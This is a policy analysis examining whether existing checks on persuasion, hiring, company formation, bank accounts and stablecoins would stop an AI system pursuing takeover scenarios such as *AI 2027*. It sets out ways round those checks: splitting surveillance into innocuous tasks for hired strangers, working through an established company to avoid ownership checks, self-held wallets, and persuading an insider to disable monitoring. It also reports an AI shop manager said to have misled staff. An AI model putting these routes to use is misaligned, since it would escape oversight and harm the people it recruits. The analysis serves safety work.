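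American states have passed narrower laws. California's, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, so it does not cover talking an engineer into handing over a password. Utah requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and to tell them without being asked in some sensitive cases, such as medical advice.

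**Telephone networks.** Singapore requires organisations that text under a name, such as a bank's, to register that name, and phones label unregistered names as likely scams. American mobile carriers have a similar private requirement for businesses that text from ordinary phone numbers. Germany requires identification from anyone buying a prepaid SIM card, but Britain and the United States do not. These checks identify the sender of a message, or at least the buyer of the SIM card, but don't cover its content. Email and many messaging services work without them, though some services ask for a phone number.

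Robocalls show how the American approach works. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that an existing law on automated calls, which generally requires the recipient's prior consent, covers AI-generated voices. Long after the calls went out, the commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

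### China's licences for news and filings for AI companions

China does license one kind of speech, online news. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, require anyone providing online news to the public to have a licence from the internet regulator. News includes commentary on politics, economics, military matters and foreign affairs, and the rules cover blogs and messaging tools as well as websites. The applicant must be a legal person established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen as editor-in-chief. Unlicensed providers can be ordered to stop and fined 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $4,500).

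A foreign-owned company could not get this licence. But the requirement covers services to the public, so a private message to one official falls outside it. Platforms that let users spread news must collect those users' real identities, as Chinese cloud companies do. Enforcement has also been uneven. Fortune (2017), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that earlier licensing rules for news on messaging apps had done little to curb unofficial sources.

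Newer Chinese rules do cover private conversation. Since 15 July 2026, companies have had to assess safety and file a report before launching public AI services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They must do both again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must tell users they are talking to AI, and must not emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. App stores must verify the assessment and filing before listing an app.

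This is a real check before launch, although the regulator reviews the reports only once a year. Fines for serious violations reach only 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The rules also exclude work assistants, customer service and scientific research, and they probably don't cover services for internal use either. They would therefore cover a virtual girlfriend but not an AI adviser in a ministry, the kind of system that does most of the persuading in *AI 2027*.

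### Experiments comparing AI with skilled persuaders

These gaps in the law would matter little if AI systems were poor at persuading people. The strongest evidence that they are good at it is a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere. It first appeared in June 2026 as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". The version revised in November, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

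In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

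AI moved opinions by 13.9 points relative to the control group in the first two experiments. The debaters moved them by 6.0 points less. They still trailed by 4.1 points after practising with a coaching tool that let them argue against the same AI. In the third experiment, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers trailed by 5.9 points.

Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. But the restriction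 changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The fourth experiment used money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence:

21.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 3.2

Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results don't directly test a disclosure rule such as Article 50. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

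Persuasion doesn't seem to require a frontier model either. In a larger study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI and its academic partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants (AISI, *How do AI models persuade*). University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that very small, widely available models could match huge proprietary ones after extra training in persuasion. Restricting only the largest developers would leave those small models available.

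AI did less well in an earlier comparison. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won only 51.2% of its contests in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged who won, which is different from measuring whether anyone changed their mind. The model dates from 2024 and is now well behind the best models.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. Among those who responded from the first three experiments, usually about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

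The follow-up is the best evidence so far against the idea that one conversation with AI permanently changes people's minds. There are also reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. The researchers paid participants to engage for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite 59 experiments on political advertising that found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience.

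The fading of persuasion matters less in some takeover scenarios than in an election. The person in the mail-order story needs to stay persuaded only until they have mixed the parcel's contents. Agent-5 talks to the same officials repeatedly, so it could persuade them again before the effect wore off. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

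### Persuading an insider

None of these experiments asked anyone to do something dangerous. At most, participants gave a well-known charity £1 that they had just received. If an AI system asked an engineer to disable her employer's monitoring, she would risk her job and possibly prison by agreeing, and she could ask a colleague what was going on. The study also used strangers, so it didn't test how persuasive an assistant could be to someone who had trusted it for years. Paying people to act is a separate issue, because an AI system could use money instead of persuasion.

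Average effects are a poor guide here anyway, because the system may need only one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in a thousand would agree to help. If an AI system asked 3,000 employees and nobody raised the alarm, the chance that at least one would agree is:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

But employees can report what they hear. Suppose that one in ten would do so, and that the system asks them one at a time until someone either agrees or reports it. The chance that someone agrees first is:

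0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

If only one in a thousand would report it, the chance rises to 50%. Employees' willingness to report a strange request may therefore matter as much as their resistance to persuasion, and an employer can encourage reporting without any new law. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks and who tells the security team. An authorised exercise in which an AI system tried to talk employees into breaking a rule that is harmless to break could measure how many comply and how many report it.

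## Checking the hiring of people

An AI system that fails to persuade someone to help may be able to pay a stranger instead. Hired people and other helpers were essential in the mail-order scenario and in *AI 2027*, and optional in Karnofsky's. In the United States, Britain and the EU, a client generally needs no licence to pay someone to collect a parcel or photograph a shop. The client may have other legal duties, but these exist mainly to protect workers, collect tax and control migration.

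### What the law requires

If a man in Bristol offers a student £20 to queue for concert tickets and the student agrees, they have a contract, even if they write nothing down. If an AI system arranged the queuing, the student's contract would presumably be with whoever the system was acting for, but the student might not know who that was. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, raises this problem about RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The site describes agents as hiring and managing workers, which leaves open whom an unpaid worker could sue.

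Regular or specialised work brings more duties, as these examples show.

| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payment reports | Businesses paying contractors | From $2,000 a year per contractor | Contractor's name, tax number and pay |
| EU and British platform reports | Task marketplaces | When workers earn money through them | Worker's identity, tax number and income |
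| US and British right-to-work checks | Employers | New employees; Britain has legislated to include gig workers | Worker's identity and permission to work |
| Singapore's employment agency licence | Agencies | Before finding workers for clients | Agency's managers and record |
| Germany's temporary work permit | Firms that lend out their staff | Before lending them | Firm's reliability |
| British gangmaster licence | Suppliers of workers | Farming, shellfish gathering and related food processing | Supplier's fitness and treatment of workers |
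| Professional licences | Workers | Before practising medicine, for example | Worker's training and record |

Every check in the last column concerns the worker or the agency. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the client is human or what larger project the task belongs to.

Some other rules do concern the client. American employers need a federal tax number, and the application for one must name a human who controls the business. But an AI system working through an existing company could use that company's number. Lawyers and accountants in Britain and the EU must identify their clients for certain kinds of work, mainly to prevent money laundering.

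A client's duties also depend on whether the worker is an employee, and courts disagree about who counts as one. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, according to JURIST. An AI system that dictates every detail of a job may strengthen the worker's claim to be an employee, because courts consider how much control the client has. But a court would normally rule on that claim only after the work had begun.

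EU law is starting to require human involvement in managing workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement a directive under which a human must take decisions such as closing a platform worker's account. The AI Act will also require human oversight of many systems that recruit or manage staff, once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Platforms and employers still don't need an official's permission for each person they hire.

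### A study of 303 listings

AI agents can use RentAHuman directly to search people's profiles, post tasks and release payment after a worker sends proof of completion. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch. They found that 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, connections meant for software, and the rest through the ordinary website.

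Posting through a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI system decided to post. A person can write a short script that posts dozens of tasks, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar give the same warning and look for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which is faster than most people could write them. But a person's script would be just as fast, so the timing is evidence of automation and doesn't show whether an AI system chose to post the tasks. The 32.7% could also be too low, because software that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

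Workers had even less information about whether a client was human. The site labelled the client "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about $1 million. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six classes, which broadly involved fraud, impersonation, manipulation and intrusive information-gathering. They then tested seven simple screening rules, mostly searches for suspicious wording, which flagged 52 listings (17.2%) with one false alarm.

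The rules may do worse on other listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones. It is also hard to reconcile the 35 entries in the six classes with the 51 abusive listings the rules supposedly caught. Still, many of the abusive listings were crude enough for a keyword search to find, and the site apparently wasn't running one.

People posted jobs involving abuse long before AI agents could. Research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site.

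### Many workers, few jobs

A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), gives a different picture of who was hiring. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. More than half (531) were already marked "cancelled". Removing advertisements and other posts that weren't real tasks left 779 listings. In 72 of these, about 9%, the client was labelled "agent" or "bot", and these clients used only 20 different names.

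Mehta and Deshkumar counted channels, while YeckehZaare counted labels, so the drop from 33% to 9% doesn't mean that AI agents had lost interest. Clients may choose the labels themselves, and the labels don't prove that an AI system acted on its own. The audit also found that 31% of the 779 tasks asked for something that would identify the worker. A worker might therefore have to reveal his identity without knowing who the client was.

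Few listings seem to have led to paid work. In February, clients had filled either 0.8% or 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's figures is right. An Ars Technica reporter "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of his article, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). He had cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. When YeckehZaare looked at two rival marketplaces in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

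In December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed tasks. JURIST had reported 776,000 sign-ups in July, so growth had slowed sharply since February, when the site gained half a million in two weeks. The founder claims on *RentAHuman*, a page published by the early investor Y Combinator, that the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue during those two weeks, which is little money for so many workers.

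Demand on these sites was weak, so AI agents were probably not hiring many people through them in 2026. An AI system with money to spend would still find plenty of applicants there, and it could also recruit through ordinary job advertisements, as some AI agents already have.

### Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has produced the best-documented cases. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on an office shop run by an AI system, which could email requests for physical help. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, these emails stayed within the experiment, and Andon Labs' own employees restocked the shelves.

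In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

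SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent, Luna, failed to schedule any staff for opening day, and that applicants did not learn at the outset that their boss would be an AI system. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

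Luna later recommended dismissing an employee who, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so only after months of warnings and a reminder from a human about the shop's rules. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hires baristas and manages the stock. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. If so, the inspectors apparently didn't consider having an AI manager a violation in itself. When the Associated Press published *The barista is human* in May 2026, the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, so it still depended on Andon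 Labs' money.

In all these cases Andon Labs provided the premises or staff and put up the money. The experiments show that an AI system can recruit and direct people on behalf of a willing company, but not that it could do so without such a company, for example by forming its own or paying workers in digital currency.

Developers' own rules may not cover AIs hiring people either. Petersson complains in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, "doesn't include anything around AIs being employers of humans".

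### Can hired people act as a safeguard?

Unlike a rented server, a hired person can ask what a job is for, refuse to do it or call the police. The staff in Stockholm questioned their manager, Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The baristas said they couldn't cook them, and when Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

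The baristas could recognise a bad order because they worked in the café and knew what it sold. Someone who accepts a single task from a stranger online usually lacks that background. JURIST argues that an AI agent could take advantage of this by splitting a project into small tasks. In its example, a client wants to know a person's daily movements, and several strangers each report one harmless-looking fact that only the client sees alongside the others. If this happened in California, some of the workers might need a private investigator's licence, but they would be unlikely to apply for one if they didn't realise they were investigating anyone.

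Workers don't always avoid tasks that look suspicious, either. Three of the abusive listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's study drew more than 70 applications each. For one of them, about 10% of views led to an application, compared with 5% or 9% for all listings, depending on which of the study's totals is right. So the suspicious wording doesn't seem to have put people off. Some applicants might have backed out once they learned more, though, and the study can't show how many readers reported a listing.

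Splitting a project has a disadvantage for the client, because more people are involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single worker who saw the whole project would have a 50% chance of reporting it. If the client instead hired 20 workers, each of whom saw one piece and had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

With 100 workers, the chance of a report would be 63%, which is worse for the client than hiring one person. Splitting the job therefore helps only if each worker's suspicion falls fast enough to make up for the larger number of workers. Even if someone did report it, a report about one small errand would give the police little useful information.

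A marketplace could see more than any of its workers if the client posted every errand from the same account. The seven screening rules wouldn't connect the errands, because they apply to each listing separately. A client could also spread the work over several sites, and identity checks would help detect that only if the sites shared information.

Some jobs are hard to split. The helper in the mail-order story would probably find the request odd even without understanding it, and could refuse. The factory workers in *AI 2027* have less reason to be suspicious because their governments support the project. A worried worker could report the factory, but the authorities would already know about it.

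## Checking companies, accounts and payments

Anyone who hires a worker or rents a server has to pay, usually from an account at a bank or payment firm. Money and companies were essential in three of the scenarios compared earlier, although in two of them people supplied both willingly. Financial firms need licences, but their customers usually only have to pass an identity check.

### Who needs the licence

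In the United States, Britain and the EU, a firm needs a licence to take deposits from the public. A firm that moves other people's money also needs one in Britain, the EU and almost every US state. Running such a business without a required licence is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to five years in prison.

Paying one's own bills doesn't require a licence. A bakery can pay its flour supplier by bank transfer without one, even if an AI system makes the payments. But an AI system that collected strangers' money and passed it on would be carrying on a business that requires a licence.

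The table includes stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

| Service | Does the provider need permission? | What must the customer show? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Yes, a banking licence | Identity; for a company, also the people behind it |
| Sending money for others | Yes, almost everywhere | Identity, sometimes only above a threshold |
| Issuing stablecoins | Yes in the EU, and in the US once a 2025 law takes effect | Identity, when buying directly from the issuer |
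| Exchanging or storing cryptocurrency | Yes in the EU and most US states | Identity |
| Forming companies for customers | Registration or licence in Britain and the EU, usually nothing in the US | Identity in Britain and the EU, nothing under US federal law |
| Self-held cryptocurrency wallet | There is no provider | Nothing |

### What a bank must find out

American banks answer to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that fights money laundering. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists their four main duties. A bank must identify its customer, identify the people who own or control a company, understand what the customer wants the account for, and watch for suspicious transactions.

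The people behind a company are its beneficial owners. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines them as anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) give an example in which two companies, A and B, own the customer. Betty holds 20% of the customer through Company A and 16⅔% through Company B:

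20 + 16⅔ = 36⅔%

Betty is therefore a beneficial owner, but Carl and Diane, who each hold 16⅔% through Company B, are not. If five partners owned 20% each, none of them would count as a beneficial owner, and the bank would need only the name of one person who runs the business.

The bank must verify that the people named are who they claim to be, for example by checking a copy of a passport. But it doesn't have to investigate who really owns the company. It may rely on what the customer's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Customers may not name stand-ins, and FinCEN expects the person named as running the company to be a senior official responsible for how it operates.

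A company whose real chief executive takes an AI system's advice on everything could probably pass this check without lying, because the check establishes which humans own and run the company but not how they make decisions.

Since February 2026, American banks have also been allowed to skip the ownership check when an existing corporate customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier information or their own risk procedures require a new check. An AI system working through an established company might therefore never trigger one.

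Banks keep monitoring accounts for suspicious transactions after they open. A bank might notice that a small bakery has started receiving large transfers from abroad, and report the transfers to FinCEN. It generally has 30 days after detecting the activity to file the report, and the money may be gone by then.

In Britain, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead, which protects the bank from prosecution. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and the bank may treat silence as consent. This works like a licence for a single payment, but only once somebody at the bank is suspicious. An AI system that paid ordinary suppliers from an ordinary company's account would give bank staff little reason for suspicion.

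### Forming a company

Most US states ask founders for a company name, an address, a fee and a registered agent, meaning someone in the state who can receive legal papers. They generally don't ask who owns the company or verify the founder's identity.

Congress tried to make ownership easier to trace with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. This was not a licence, because companies reported after they had formed. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. On 11 August 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it had collected on US persons. The final rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership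 Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

Some foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners. New York's own ownership reporting law for limited liability companies covers only those formed outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*.

The exemption may not last. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes To The Corporate Transparency Act* predicts that opponents will argue in court that the Treasury had no power to exempt the main group of companies that Congress meant to cover. A later administration could also restore the reporting duty, because the act remains law. While the exemption stands, banks will have to rely on their own checks, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) points out.

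Britain, by contrast, has tightened its checks. Its company register used to accept almost anything. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking up the post, and people with significant control shortly after the company registers them. Every British company also needs at least one human director.

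EU countries set their own rules for forming companies. In Germany, a notary must certify the founding of a private limited company. A directive adopted in December 2024 will require every member state to check a new company's founding documents before registering it. EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners.

### A company without people

All these rules assume that a company has humans behind it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that it might not need any. The members of a limited liability company (LLC) can agree to run it in almost any way, so Bayern argues that a founder could commit the company to following a program's decisions and then leave. If the company survived without members, the program would control a legal person that could own property and make contracts, even though the program itself was not a legal person.

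Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that this misreads statutes that legislators wrote for businesses with people in them. Many states also follow a model law that dissolves an LLC if it goes 90 consecutive days without a member. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed with Bayern and found the result alarming. He doubted states would close the gap, because they compete for the fees companies pay. No court appears to have settled the question.

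Even if Bayern is right, a company without owners would have trouble opening an American bank account. Nobody would hold 25% of it, but the bank must still identify one individual who runs it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) likewise assumes that an AI system using a company or trust would depend on human directors or beneficiaries. The AI-run corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose would have identifiable human owners, so they don't depend on Bayern's argument.

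The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personality to AI systems, as well as to animals and features of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The three existing laws don't stop a company from doing what an AI system recommends.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, share the Law Commission's concern that developers could use legal personality as a shield. But they see a practical reason for a limited form of it, because it would give victims something to sue and courts assets to seize.

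### Stablecoins and self-held wallets

A self-held wallet is a program or device that stores the secret key to some cryptocurrency. Xu explains that creating one requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, with no approval from a government or bank. Software can do this as easily as a person can. Licensing applies to the firms that issue, exchange and store cryptocurrency.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 will allow only approved companies to issue payment stablecoins. These can be subsidiaries of banks, firms with federal approval or, below $10 billion in coins, firms with state approval. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. Anyone who knowingly issues coins without permission risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to five years in prison. Issuers must identify their customers and be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to. People who only hold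 or spend the coins don't need a licence.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation similarly allows only banks and licensed electronic-money firms to issue a stablecoin tied to a single currency such as the euro, and it requires exchanges and storage services to be authorised. A separate regulation requires these services to identify both parties to a transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the service must also check whether the wallet belongs to the customer.

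When one self-held wallet pays another, neither the GENIUS Act nor the EU rules require anyone to check identities. An AI system could therefore receive and spend stablecoins without an identity check if it dealt only with people who accepted them. It would normally face a check when it tried to exchange the stablecoins for money in a bank account.

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the coins in a cryptographic wallet, even if, as Qu and colleagues write, nobody can disable the wallet itself at the protocol level. The largest issuers have frozen coins at the request of law enforcement. Transactions are also usually visible on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money even if they don't know who holds the key. However, freezing works only after somebody has identified the wallet as suspicious.

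### Payment systems built for AI agents

Several companies have built payment systems for AI agents, and these systems differ in how closely they tie the agent to a human. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" that record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard have systems that help shops recognise approved agents acting for a cardholder. In the card systems, a bank has already identified the cardholder, so the agent uses a human's or company's access to the financial system.

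A payment protocol called x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, requires less. A website states its price and a program pays immediately, usually in stablecoins. The program doesn't need an account with the seller, and the protocol doesn't require proof that a human approved the purchase. However, a firm that processes the payment may screen the wallet against sanctions lists.

These are private arrangements, and the law doesn't require a seller to choose the stricter kind. Mandates help settle disputes over whether a customer authorised a purchase, but they are less useful against an AI system whose principal has given it wide authority and stopped monitoring it.

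### Mystery shopping for companies

Researchers have posed as customers to test how well firms check identities. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the first large experiment of this kind. In 2010 and 2011 they emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies for customers, in 182 countries. The emails came from fictitious consultants who asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the customers at random so that some looked riskier than others.

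The standard they were testing came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It requires that the authorities be able to trace a company to its real owners. Findley and colleagues count 7,146 approaches, of which 2,781 received a reply. In 616 replies, the firm was willing to form the company without any identification:

616 ÷ 2,781 ≈ 22%

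About a quarter of the replies asked for an authenticated identity document, another quarter asked for identification but didn't require authentication, and the rest refused the business. The research network EGAP reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that 48% of replies failed to demand proper identification. That figure apparently combines the firms that asked for nothing with those that accepted an unauthenticated document.

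The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The table shows the share that ended in each outcome. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Authenticated identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Identification required, but not authenticated | 10.2% | 9.1% |
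| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the second round, only about one reply in seven asked for authenticated identification, down from one in four. Findley and colleagues put little weight on the apparent decline because the list of firms changed between rounds. But a decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement. Both rounds took place before Britain began verifying directors' identities, so the British results may be out of date.

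Firms in rich countries were worse at checking identity than firms in tax havens. In the first round, a customer would have had to approach about ten firms in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) to find one that asked for no identification, compared with more than 25 in tax havens. American firms rarely replied, but 274 of the 660 that did (about 42%) required no identification.

A country's laws were a poor guide to what its firms did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' replies with their countries' FATF grades. The grade for company ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour, and two other relevant grades explained almost none. Findley and colleagues found that a broader index of financial regulation explained 17% of the variation in the first-round results, so stricter laws may still help.

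### Mystery shopping for bank accounts

A company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers then tested banks. They formed 12 real companies in different countries and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless.

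Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks replied, offered accounts and properly identified owners at much the same rates whether or not the customer was risky, though signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and unanswered emails. Banks were also indifferent to the size of the business on offer, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million in annual revenue. The researchers think banks may simply be following routines.

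About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a representative's papers might have been enough. This is the weakness most relevant to an AI system, which would need a human representative anyway. But the experiment measured replies to emails, and a bank that was vague at first might still have asked for the owner's passport before opening an account.

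A bank that follows a routine may ignore warning signs, but it may also ask every customer for the same documents. If so, an AI system with no human or company behind it would struggle to open an account even if it raised no suspicion. An AI system working through a genuine company would have the documents, and the banks seem indifferent to risk, so they might not check much further.

### How much criminal money do the checks catch?

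The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze perhaps 0.2% of it. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2016 that EU countries provisionally seized about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and permanently confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that policies against money laundering deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their income and cost more than a hundred times what they recover.

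These estimates differ partly because they count different things. Seized money may later go back to its owner, and police sometimes find criminal cash without help from a bank. The total amount of criminal money is also uncertain, because criminals hide it. If the authorities confiscate $2 billion, that is 2% of the total if the total is $100 billion, but 0.2% if it is $1 trillion. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who study financial crime, have argued that the available data are too poor to show whether the system works.

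Defenders of the checks add that they have purposes other than confiscation. Bank records help to convict people, and some criminals may give up because moving the money is too difficult. A bank can also stop payments by refusing or closing an account, even if nobody seizes the money. The percentages don't measure any of these effects, although a closed account might matter most to an AI system trying to pay for computing power.

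## Checking the activities that do need a licence

Anyone who wants to handle dangerous pathogens, use radioactive material, operate satellites or put up large buildings has to apply for a licence. Nobody needs a licence of their own to rent a server, hire a courier or open a company bank account.

The times in the table are rough because they vary by country and application. The last column refers to the five scenarios compared earlier.

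| Activity | Who must hold the permission | Typical time to get it | Role in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous pathogens | Laboratory | Months | Option in Karnofsky's and *AI 2027* |
| Using radioactive material | Company or hospital that uses it | Weeks to months | None |
| Making nuclear fuel or running a reactor | Operator | Years; the US now aims for 18 months for new reactors | None |
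| Making or selling military weapons | Maker or dealer, and often the buyer | Months | Option in Karnofsky's, *AI 2027* and Christiano's |
| Buying or selling explosives | Both buyer and seller | Up to 90 days in the US | As for weapons |
| Using reserved radio frequencies | Operator of the transmitter | Days for a simple business radio, years for a mobile network | None |
| Operating a satellite | Operator | Often six months or more | None |
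| Flying a crewed aircraft | Pilot, plus approval of the aircraft | Months for a pilot, years for a new design | None |
| Building a data centre or factory | Developer | Months to years | Essential in *AI 2027*; elsewhere only if existing buildings are not enough |
| Connecting it to the grid | Developer | Often years | As for buildings |

### What the licences cover

American laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they hold any of several dozen dangerous microbes and toxins, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Britain requires laboratories only to notify the Home Office before keeping listed pathogens, although the riskiest work also needs consent from the safety regulator. EU countries set their own rules within common standards for protecting workers. Germany, for example, requires a permit to work with most human pathogens.

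The White House added a separate policy in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the policy restricts some research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful. It classifies research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens.

Some common equipment contains radioactive material, such as the gauges builders use to measure the density of soil. Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) reports that American companies using such devices need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. The NRC granted one to undercover officials within four weeks in 2007. Britain and the EU also require permits or registration, depending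 on the risk.

The threshold depends on how much harm the material could do. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes five categories of radioactive source. Someone who handled a category 1 source without its shielding could die within an hour, while sources in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

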